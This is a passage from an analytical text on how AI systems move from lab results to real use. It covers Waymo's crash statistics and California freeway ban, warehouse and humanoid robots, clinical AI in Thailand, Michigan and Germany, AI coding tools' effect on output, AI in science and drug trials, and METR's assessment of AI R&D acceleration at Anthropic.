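Google hired engineers from these teams and started its own project in 2009. The engineers picked ten 100-mile routes on Californian public roads and completed all of them by the autumn of 2010, with a person ready to take over. The remaining problem was rare events, which short tests hardly ever include. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 100,000 miles, a 1,000-mile test has only about a 1% chance of including it. Google responded with far more test driving, simulation, and detailed maps showing where the car should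 expect every kerb and traffic light, which then had to be kept up to date.

Human backup drivers turned out to be a weak point because they could stop paying attention. Around 2013, Google lent employees cars that drove themselves on freeways, and videos showed some of them using their phones or napping. The company gave up on handing control back to a human and aimed for a car that needed no driver. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

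Google's project became the company Waymo in 2016, and in 2020 it opened a paid driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, where streets are wide and the weather is mostly dry. Waymo extended the service to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. In 2020, its cars drove about 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a driver. By March 2026, the fleet was covering over 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), or about 74,000 miles every three hours.

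Waymo had to replace the work that human drivers do besides driving. It needs depots where staff clean and charge the cars, and in Atlanta it has paid delivery drivers to shut doors that passengers left open. Cars can also send requests for advice to remote staff in uncertain situations. In December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that some cars sat waiting and blocked the junctions. Waymo presumably had enough remote staff for an ordinary day, when such requests are spread out.

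Driverless cars also have to get out of the way of emergency services. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department complained of dozens of cases in which cars from Waymo and its rival Cruise had interfered with its crews. In October that year, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi service.

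### The operational design domain

Waymo could carry its first passengers before its cars were able to drive in snow, because it could choose cities where snow rarely falls. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which it is meant to operate, such as place, weather, road type and speed. To use Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula, a laboratory has to find out how common each condition is at the new site, whereas a taxi company can reduce the share of some conditions to zero by excluding them from its domain.

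Limiting when a driverless taxi operates can greatly lower its crash rate without changing how the car drives. Suppose a car has 1 crash per million miles in dry weather and 20 in snow, and 5% of its miles are in snow. Its overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 crashes per million miles. If the company stops the service when it snows, the rate falls to 1, but passengers lose their taxi on days when they may least want to walk.

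The car or its operator also has to notice when conditions have moved outside the domain. This is easy for a boundary on a map but much harder for something that appears without warning. Ando's *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* extends the idea of a domain to indoor robots, adding workplace routines and the limits of what the robot's model can recognise. A hospital delivery robot may be inside its map and still be unable to work because the lifts are full or the staff have changed their routine. Ando argues that a robot ready for deployment should detect this and then restrict what it does, hand over to a person or stop safely.

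Waymo began offering the public freeway rides only in November 2025, partly because stopping safely is much harder at 65 miles an hour. Carnegie Mellon's minivan had started on freeways in 1995 because steering there is comparatively simple. But a car without a driver also has to deal with whatever goes wrong, and on a freeway it has less time to react and nowhere good to stop.

### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

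Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities. Up to June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. The count includes crashes that other road users caused.

The human rate comes from police records. Waymo adjusted it to give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also raised the rate to account for injury crashes not reported to the police, about 32% of the total according to a federal estimate. Without this second adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74%.

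| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Estimate for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but about 59% of the crashes that Waymo's cars avoided, because the estimated crash rate for human drivers there is so high. If that estimate were twice the true rate, the overall reduction in crashes would fall to about 76%, which is still large.

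Waymo has an interest in the result, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did one in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, but people rarely call the police about a scratch. The researchers therefore read the written account of each incident from July 2021 to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Per mile, that was 68% fewer crashes than human drivers had, and there were 81% fewer injury crashes.

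Their result depends heavily on which incidents they counted. Counting all 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars would have given a rate of about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate of 4.06. Counting only the 25 they were sure about would have put the rate 88% below the human one. They also included 39 doubtful cases, so their estimate of 68% below the human rate is cautious. But they had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles driven. Lin and colleagues warn that crash reports cannot show which company is safer without mileage figures, and Waymo's competitors publish few or none.

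The two analyses differ most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, and found that Waymo had only 35% fewer crashes. This comparison is probably unfair to Waymo, because its cars drove mainly in the dense city. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that result is based on two crashes.

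Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, because a human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt. In the IIHS crashes, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Empty cars can't explain most of the difference, though, because Waymo's analysis also found 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

The types of crash make the result more believable. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where people often cause crashes by running red lights or misjudging a gap. They had only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hardly ever hit the car in front but were still fairly often hit from behind, which even a good driver cannot always prevent.

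The evidence for a large reduction in injury crashes on city streets in these places seems strong, but there is less evidence about deaths. At the human rate in the IIHS data, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, which is too few for a precise comparison, and Waymo does not yet publish a separate result for fatal crashes. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so the figures do not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a careful driver. The figures also combine many versions of the software. An update could make the cars better or worse, and a change in the rate of serious crashes would take months of driving to detect.

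IIHS president David Harkey concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers" (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS, 2026). The scale was limited partly because both analyses left out freeways.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. A separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and to corrective steps by Waymo, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

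The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its other markets. The company kept driving on city streets, which the order allowed.

Cars with 82% fewer injury crashes could still be an imminent hazard. One explanation is that the analysis covered only city streets, so it couldn't have detected a problem on freeways. But even an analysis that included freeways could have missed this one, because rare conditions have little effect on an average. Suppose a car has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary conditions and 67 near roadworks, where it drives one mile in every 10,000. The higher rate is the relevant one for road workers, but the car's overall rate would be about 0.68, still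 82% below the human estimate.

The analysis also counts only crashes. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, according to Waymo, these incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have raised the crash rate. A regulator still has good reason to act before someone is hit, particularly after one attempted fix has failed.

Driverless cars are also more likely than human drivers to make the same mistakes as each other. If one person drives past the cones because they were looking at a phone, the next driver will probably stop. Three Waymo cars in the same closure probably had the same fault, and other cars with the same software would have it too. But shared software also means that one good update can correct the whole fleet, whereas millions of people have to learn about roadworks separately.

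According to reports on the ban, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to recognise a closure that should have stopped them. Human drivers enter roadworks too, and hundreds of people die in US work zones every year, but the reports give no human rate for comparison, so they don't show whether the cars were worse than people at avoiding roadworks. The ban removed freeways from the cars' operational design domain and left the city streets, where Waymo has a long record and good results.

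### Controlled and forgiving settings

Other robots show a similar pattern. Epoch AI surveyed 14 tasks for robots that act without human control and placed each at one of five stages.

| Stage | What robots have achieved | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out rubbish |
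| Validated in the laboratory | Most of the task, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting parcels, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking varied items in a warehouse, working underwater |

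Epoch AI's main finding is that robots work where the setting is controlled or tolerates small errors. A warehouse owner controls what comes in and where everything goes. The sea is uncontrolled, but an inspection robot can drift ten centimetres off course and still film a pipeline. Kitchens are also uncontrolled, and a robot reaching for a glass there can't be ten centimetres off. No robot in the survey had cleaned a kitchen from start to finish.

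The survey's ratings are its authors' judgements, often based only on company videos and claims. The survey also predates Figure's test of Helix 2.5 in rented homes, so some of the household ratings may already be too low. But the overall pattern doesn't depend on any one rating.

Warehouse picking is the best example of robots handling objects successfully. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, takes items as different as books and bags of sweets from storage shelves at close to human speed. It works in an area without people and calls for help with items it can't handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, but an employee has to move it into place first. In interviews with Epoch AI, roboticists estimated that such systems are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%, but these figures don't come from published records. A robot that makes 5,000 picks a day would fail 50 times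 at 99% and five times at 99.9%, which could determine whether one person can look after two robots or twenty.

Towel folding has also become a commercial service. DYNA Robotics' machine folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels were accepted. The other 2,000 or so amount to roughly two a day for each client, and a rejected towel only needs refolding. Each towel is a separate job, so one bad fold doesn't affect the others. Epoch AI still rates laundry in general as validated only in the laboratory, because these towels were nearly identical and household laundry varies.

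Some deployed robots are much slower than people, but Epoch AI doesn't consider speed the main obstacle. A robot that takes twice as long over each item can match a person's daily output by working 16 hours instead of eight. Longer hours can't make up for unreliability, because someone has to be there to deal with the robot's mistakes.

### Where humanoid robots are used

Developers build humanoid robots to work in places designed for people without rebuilding them, but most of the robots are not yet doing such work. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, cites estimates from the market research firm IDC that manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. About 70% went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. The other 30%, or about 7,500 robots, went into real work, more than double the roughly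 3,000 in the whole of 2025.

Working robots mostly do narrow jobs. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic boxes at a warehouse in Georgia. At sites of the parts maker Schaeffler, it moved about 25,000 with roughly 98% accuracy, which implies about 500 errors. Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. A BMW manager said the robots in the company's more recent trial are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

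Chinese factories are also introducing humanoids one workstation at a time. In People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), the company Aitu reports that its robots successfully separate pieces of fabric 97% of the time, for a single type of product and fabric. Another company, PIABOT Robotics, reports that its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. That result is still compatible with a true error rate of about 1 in 760, and one shift can't show how the robot holds up over months of dust, heat and wear, which the article lists as problems for factory robots.

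Ben Armstrong, who studies manufacturing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". He argues that simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. This is a serious objection as long as each humanoid does one job in one place. It would be much weaker if the same robot could learn a new job in an afternoon, but none of these deployments has tested that.

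### Changing the place to suit the machine

Engineers can also leave the machine as it is and change the place it works in. The sociologist Bruno Latour argued in *Give Me a Laboratory and I Will Raise the World* (1983) that laboratory results generally spread in this way. His main example is Louis Pasteur's vaccine against anthrax, a disease that was killing French sheep and cattle. In May 1881, Pasteur took the vaccine from his laboratory to a farm at Pouilly-le-Fort, south-east of Paris. His team vaccinated about half of some 50 sheep, then injected the whole group with anthrax. On 2 June the vaccinated sheep were still alive and the others were dead or dying.

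Latour points out that the farm had to become more like a laboratory before the vaccine could work there. Pasteur's team had to mark the animals, keep the vaccine clean, inject it correctly and on schedule, and record what happened. On Latour's account, the vaccine could spread across France only if these practices spread with it.

This account is convincing about the trial, but it can give the impression that every result needs a laboratory built around it. Pasteur's colleague Charles Chamberland reported in 1894 that vets had vaccinated more than three million French sheep, with losses of under 1%, compared with about 10% before. The farms had learned to use a syringe and follow a timetable but were otherwise much the same. A robot arm depends far more on its surroundings than a vaccine does, because most of the conditions a vaccine needs are inside the sheep.

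Amazon's warehouses show how far such changes can go. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, whose low, wheeled robots drive under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker, who picks out the items. The robots find their way by reading coded stickers on the floor, and a fence keeps people out of the area. Kiva's engineers therefore didn't have to teach a robot to recognise a toothbrush or avoid a pedestrian. Amazon now has over a million robots, most of them with limited autonomy.

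The owner has to pay for the floor, the fence and the software that connects the robots to everything else. Agility charges employers about $500,000 just to test Digit in their own operations. These costs are easier to bear when they are spread over a large volume of work. A $2 million conversion that lasts five years adds 4 cents to each pick in a warehouse that makes 10 million picks a year, but $8 in a shop that makes 50,000. Changing the layout later may also mean paying for part of the conversion again.

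Some places can't change in this way. A building site looks different every day as the work progresses. Few people would want to live with bolted-down furniture and identical plates to help a robot. A street has no single owner who could clear it, and cyclists, children and fire crews have as much right to be there as a taxi company.

Streets have changed to suit machines before. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes how American motoring groups in the 1920s campaigned to make pedestrians cross only at set places, and popularised the word "jaywalker" for those who didn't. Freeways later excluded pedestrians. But crews still have to close freeways for repairs, as they did on Route 101. Road authorities could require crews to report every closure to the cars electronically, and some US states already publish data on closures. The cars would then depend on every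 crew reporting closures correctly and on time.

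## AI in hospitals, software firms and research laboratories

A hospital that buys an AI system has to fit it into work that nurses, doctors and patients already do, whereas Waymo can choose which roads its cars use. Even an accurate system may help nobody if a step before or after it fails. Two early cases, in Thailand and Michigan, are especially well documented.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

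Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which doctors can often prevent if they find the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only around 200 retina specialists. Nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, whose answer could take ten weeks. A Google program could grade a photograph within minutes. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program* (2019), Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues tested the program on about 25,000 stored Thai photographs. It identified 97% of the cases that needed a referral, compared with 74% for the screening programme's graders.

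For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues interviewed nurses at 11 clinics and watched them use the program to screen eye photographs. In the first six months, it returned no grade for 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%) because their quality was too low. Most of the clinics had no room that staff could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim. If the program rejected 21% of photographs at random and each patient needed one usable photograph of each eye, 38% of patients would have at least one rejected. The real share was probably lower, since a bright room tends to spoil both photographs of the same person.

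Giving no grade is sensible when a dim photograph might hide disease, but the study's rules required patients without a grade to see a specialist, sometimes at a hospital an hour's drive away. Some nurses therefore advised patients not to take part. The program also needed an internet connection, and uploading a photograph took a minute or more at some clinics. A two-hour outage at one clinic cut the number of patients screened that day from about 200 to 100.

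The team learned which step to change by watching nurses at 11 clinics, although these observations couldn't measure how often the program was right. Specialists began to look at the rejected photographs before anyone sent the patient to hospital. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022), a later study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, found that the program caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for specialists who read the same photographs. The program's accuracy carried over fairly well from stored images to working clinics, and most of the early trouble came from the lighting, the internet connection and the referral rule.

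### Epic's sepsis warnings

In the Michigan case, the model's predictions were themselves the problem. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours, so doctors want to start antibiotics early. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, supplied a model that gave each patient a sepsis risk score. Hundreds of hospitals used the model.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They checked its scores from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital against who developed sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported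 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong's team found 0.63.

At the alert level tested, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Doctors had already treated most of the patients it caught, and only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, or one useful warning for every 38 alerts.

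Mondal and Bhardwaj include the model among their 28 cases of good scores without useful results, and note that its internal validation had been strong. A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), helps explain the difference. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from signs that a doctor already suspected an infection.

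Both studies come from one hospital. A lower alert threshold would have missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms. In 2022 Epic released a new version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Local training should help where patients differ between hospitals, but it would not help if the model still learned from doctors' orders.

### Clinical AI in routine use since then

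*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers breast screening of 463,094 women at 12 German sites. The software marked clearly normal images and warned radiologists when they were about to classify an image as normal that it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and they called back about the same share of women in both groups for further tests.

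The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for who had read the images and for the software's rating, which removes only some of the possible bias. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, makes the result more convincing. Among about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers and reduced readings by 44%. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in 2026 that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common with AI than without it.

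Screening programmes already supplied most of what the software depended on. Trained staff took the images in a standard way on similar machines, a radiologist was available to read them, and clinics had an established route for women who needed more tests. The Thai nurses who worked in bright rooms with slow internet connections had much less of this support.

Language models have also worked in ordinary clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. A model from OpenAI checked the clinician's notes in the background and showed a red warning if it found a serious problem. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. They left many red warnings unresolved at first, but fewer after Penda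 coached them and tracked their use of the tool. The study did not find a clear difference in whether patients felt better afterwards, and both companies had an interest in a good result. Unlike in the trial where members of the public did worse with a language model than with their usual methods, a trained person in Nairobi collected the symptoms and judged the advice.

Routine use can also create a dependency that a short trial would miss. Doctors at four Polish centres began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the examinations these doctors did without AI before and after that change. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The patients or the workload may have changed over the same months, so this is only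 moderate evidence that the doctors lost skill. A hospital would still want to know how well its doctors perform when the software is down.

### More code and a queue for review

Software firms are a good place to study what happens after an AI finishes its task, because their systems record every step. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used about 300 million of these records from 718 firms, covering January 2021 to March 2026. The records show when developers wrote code, how long reviews took and when finished work reached users.

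The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, and Chen and Stratton used these differences to estimate the tools' effect. They compared the change in one group with the change in another over the same months, as in the study of developers who lost Fable 5. Economists call the version with different adoption dates a staggered difference-in-differences design.

| Outcome | After adopting AI assistants | After adopting AI agents |
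|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not statistically significant) | +30% |
| Saved changes to code | +9% | +20% |
| Changes submitted for review | +5% (not statistically significant) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small increase, not statistically significant | Small increase, not statistically significant |

For agents, the data rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished work. The tasks did not seem to be bigger either, judging by a program that predicted how long each would take an engineer. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and more submitted changes needed revision. This fits the study in which open-source maintainers refused many AI-written changes that had passed every test.

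Some of the shortfall would have appeared even if review had gone smoothly. By Amdahl's law, if coding takes 30% of a project's time, making it 30% faster raises total output by only about 7%. The low output figure alone is therefore weak evidence of a bottleneck in review, and the review records are much better evidence.

The comparison would be misleading if, for example, firms tended to buy agents just as they were expanding, because the expansion would then look like an effect of AI. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on security checks, legal approval and pilots, which take longer at some firms for reasons that have little to do with growth. This is plausible, though a firm trying to grow quickly might also speed up legal approval.

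Firms that have already adopted AI can also distort the comparison if they are used as the comparison group. Suppose AI adds 5 points to a firm's output every quarter after adoption. A late adopter gains 5 points in its first quarter, but so does an early adopter that has had the tool for a year, so subtracting one gain from the other gives an estimated effect of zero. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each adopter only with firms that have not adopted yet, although few of those may be left by the end of the study.

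The firms in the data all paid for a service that tracks their engineers, so they may be better organised than most. Chen and Stratton count a whole firm as an adopter even if some of its developers never open the tool, which makes the effect on each user look smaller. Many firms had used agents for only a short time by March 2026 and may not have reorganised their reviews yet. The study found no significant change in employment, and for agents it rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff.

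A separate study of more than 100,000 developers found a similar pattern with much larger numbers. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that developers who used every kind of AI tool increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but projects increased by 50% and releases by 30%. App stores received more new apps, with no matching rise in downloads. The download result may have little to do with review, since people have limited time for apps.

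The study itself, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimates how easily AI can replace human effort across the whole process. The measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the two must always go together and grows as one can replace the other. Their estimate is 0.25. If AI effort $A$ and human effort $H$ have equal weight and both start at 1, this value gives an output of:

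$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Doubling the AI effort then raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights would show the same flattening. The elasticity describes how firms worked during the study, and it would rise if AI took over part of the review. Eastwood reports that Demirer also expects AI to shorten later steps, such as approvals, and advises firms to move people to those steps.

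### More hypotheses than experiments

In many laboratories, experiments limit the pace of work, as code review does in software firms. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that around 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

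Research can speed up even while the backlog of untested ideas grows. For example, a laboratory might be able to run 20 tests a month and have 18 new ideas a month worth testing. If AI raises the number of ideas to 30, the laboratory runs two more tests a month than before, but its backlog grows by ten a month. If AI also helps it choose which ideas to test, and the share of tests that succeed rises from 10% to 15%, successes rise from 1.8 to 3 a month.

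The survey can't show whether this is happening, because it asked for impressions. Developers in METR's first trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and scientists could be just as wrong about their seven hours. Codreanu and colleagues recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Many of the research team also work for Google, which sells AI. A backlog is probably easier to judge than time saved, since scientists can count the experiments waiting.

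Checking the AI's work takes up some of the time the AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of the saved time on checking. Checking is harder in some fields than in others. A mathematician can have a computer check a proof, but a biologist has to make a protein and test it to check a prediction about it. James Zou, who builds AI systems for research at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

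*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. More than half of the average scientist's messages concerned reading and writing. OpenAI ran the study, and all the scientists had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so it provides little evidence about colleagues who avoid AI. Reading and writing were rarely the slowest part of laboratory work, though, which fits the survey. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

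### What fixes the length of a drug trial

Drug development has the longest wait between research and use. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both a target and a molecule for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company says it took about 18 months from starting the project to selecting a candidate drug, rentosertib, in early 2021. Human trials began later that year. In a 71-patient trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost an average of 20.

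That trial was too small and short to show that the drug is safe and keeps working. Insilico Medicine announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026) that a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval, had begun on 9 September. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well. The project would then have taken about ten or eleven years in total, and finding the molecule instantly would have shortened it by a year and a half.

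Biology sets some of this time. In an earlier 52-week trial of nintedanib, an existing drug for the same disease, patients on placebo lost about 240 millilitres of lung capacity and patients on the drug about 115. The difference of 125 millilitres built up over the year, and no computer can make a patient's lungs decline faster. But researchers can partly make up for a shorter trial by recruiting more people. The number of patients each group needs is roughly:

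$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the expected difference between the groups and $\sigma$ is how much results vary from patient to patient. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If $\sigma$ is 300 millilitres, a one-year trial needs about 90 patients in each group. After three months the difference would be only about 31 millilitres, so the trial would need about 1,445 patients in each group, 16 times as many. Finding that many people with a rare disease could take longer than the nine months saved. A three-month trial would also miss any side effect that takes six months to appear.

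Other delays come from rules, and the people who make the rules can shorten those delays. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to review a typical new drug in about ten months, or six for a priority drug. The referral rule in the Thai clinics was even easier to change because the research team had written it. Rules often exist for a good reason, so shortening a step may increase risk.

Many delays come from habit. Researchers often spend months preparing a trial, but in March 2020 the British RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments enrolled its first patient nine days after its organisers drafted the plan. By June it had shown that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, reduced deaths. Vaccine developers went from the virus's genetic sequence to the first British authorisation in under 11 months by overlapping stages usually done in sequence and by making doses before they knew the trial results.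 They still had to wait for enough people in their trials to catch the virus. Governments paid for the doses in advance, which they are unlikely to do for most drugs.

### The argument that AI will spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on steps like these in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, but to take decades to have its full effect. They distinguish inventing better AI methods, which are what benchmarks mostly measure, from making useful products, deciding to use them, and slowly reorganising work around them.

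Electricity is the usual precedent. In 1900, almost two decades after Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York, electric motors drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories. A steam engine turned one long shaft that ran every machine, and owners who just replaced the engine with a big motor gained little. As the economist Paul David describes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory floor, which often meant building a new factory.

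Narayanan and Kapoor think caution will slow AI most where mistakes do the most harm, and Epic's sepsis model is one of their examples. Developers also learn some things only from use. Waymo, for instance, could not have worked out in advance everything that happens on a street. Competition doesn't necessarily speed up deployment, because a company that moves too early can lose its permits, as Cruise did. Evidence from software and science adds to their case by showing that when AI speeds up one step, work piles up at the next. The last bottleneck is likely to be the step that is hardest to speed up.

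This argument holds even for a perfect model, which would still have to wait for a patient's lungs to respond, a regulator to decide and a hospital to budget for it. The argument is weaker for steps that consist of thinking and reading, such as code review, because a better model could take over those steps without anybody building a new factory.

AI also needs less new equipment than electricity did, because people can reach it through phones and computers they already own. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, and that at least 700 million use leading systems every week. In some countries more than 50% of people use AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than 10% do. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such figures count someone who asks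 one question a week the same as a developer who uses AI all day.

Revenue figures help address that objection, though only partly, because heavy users pay more. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts' forecasts were more accurate but still too low, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

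Todd's result is a good reason to distrust claims that AI progress is about to slow down because it usually falls short of expectations. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI changes the rest of the economy. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study were also paying for AI, and their output hardly rose. The forecasts also cover a single period of rapid growth, so a person who underestimated that growth would have been wrong on many questions at once. Eighteen months is also too short to test a prediction about decades.

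### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to assess whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. They had access to internal data and held about 15 interviews with employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottleneck, such as a lack of computing power or data, holding progress back.

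Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. One explanation METR offers is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep.

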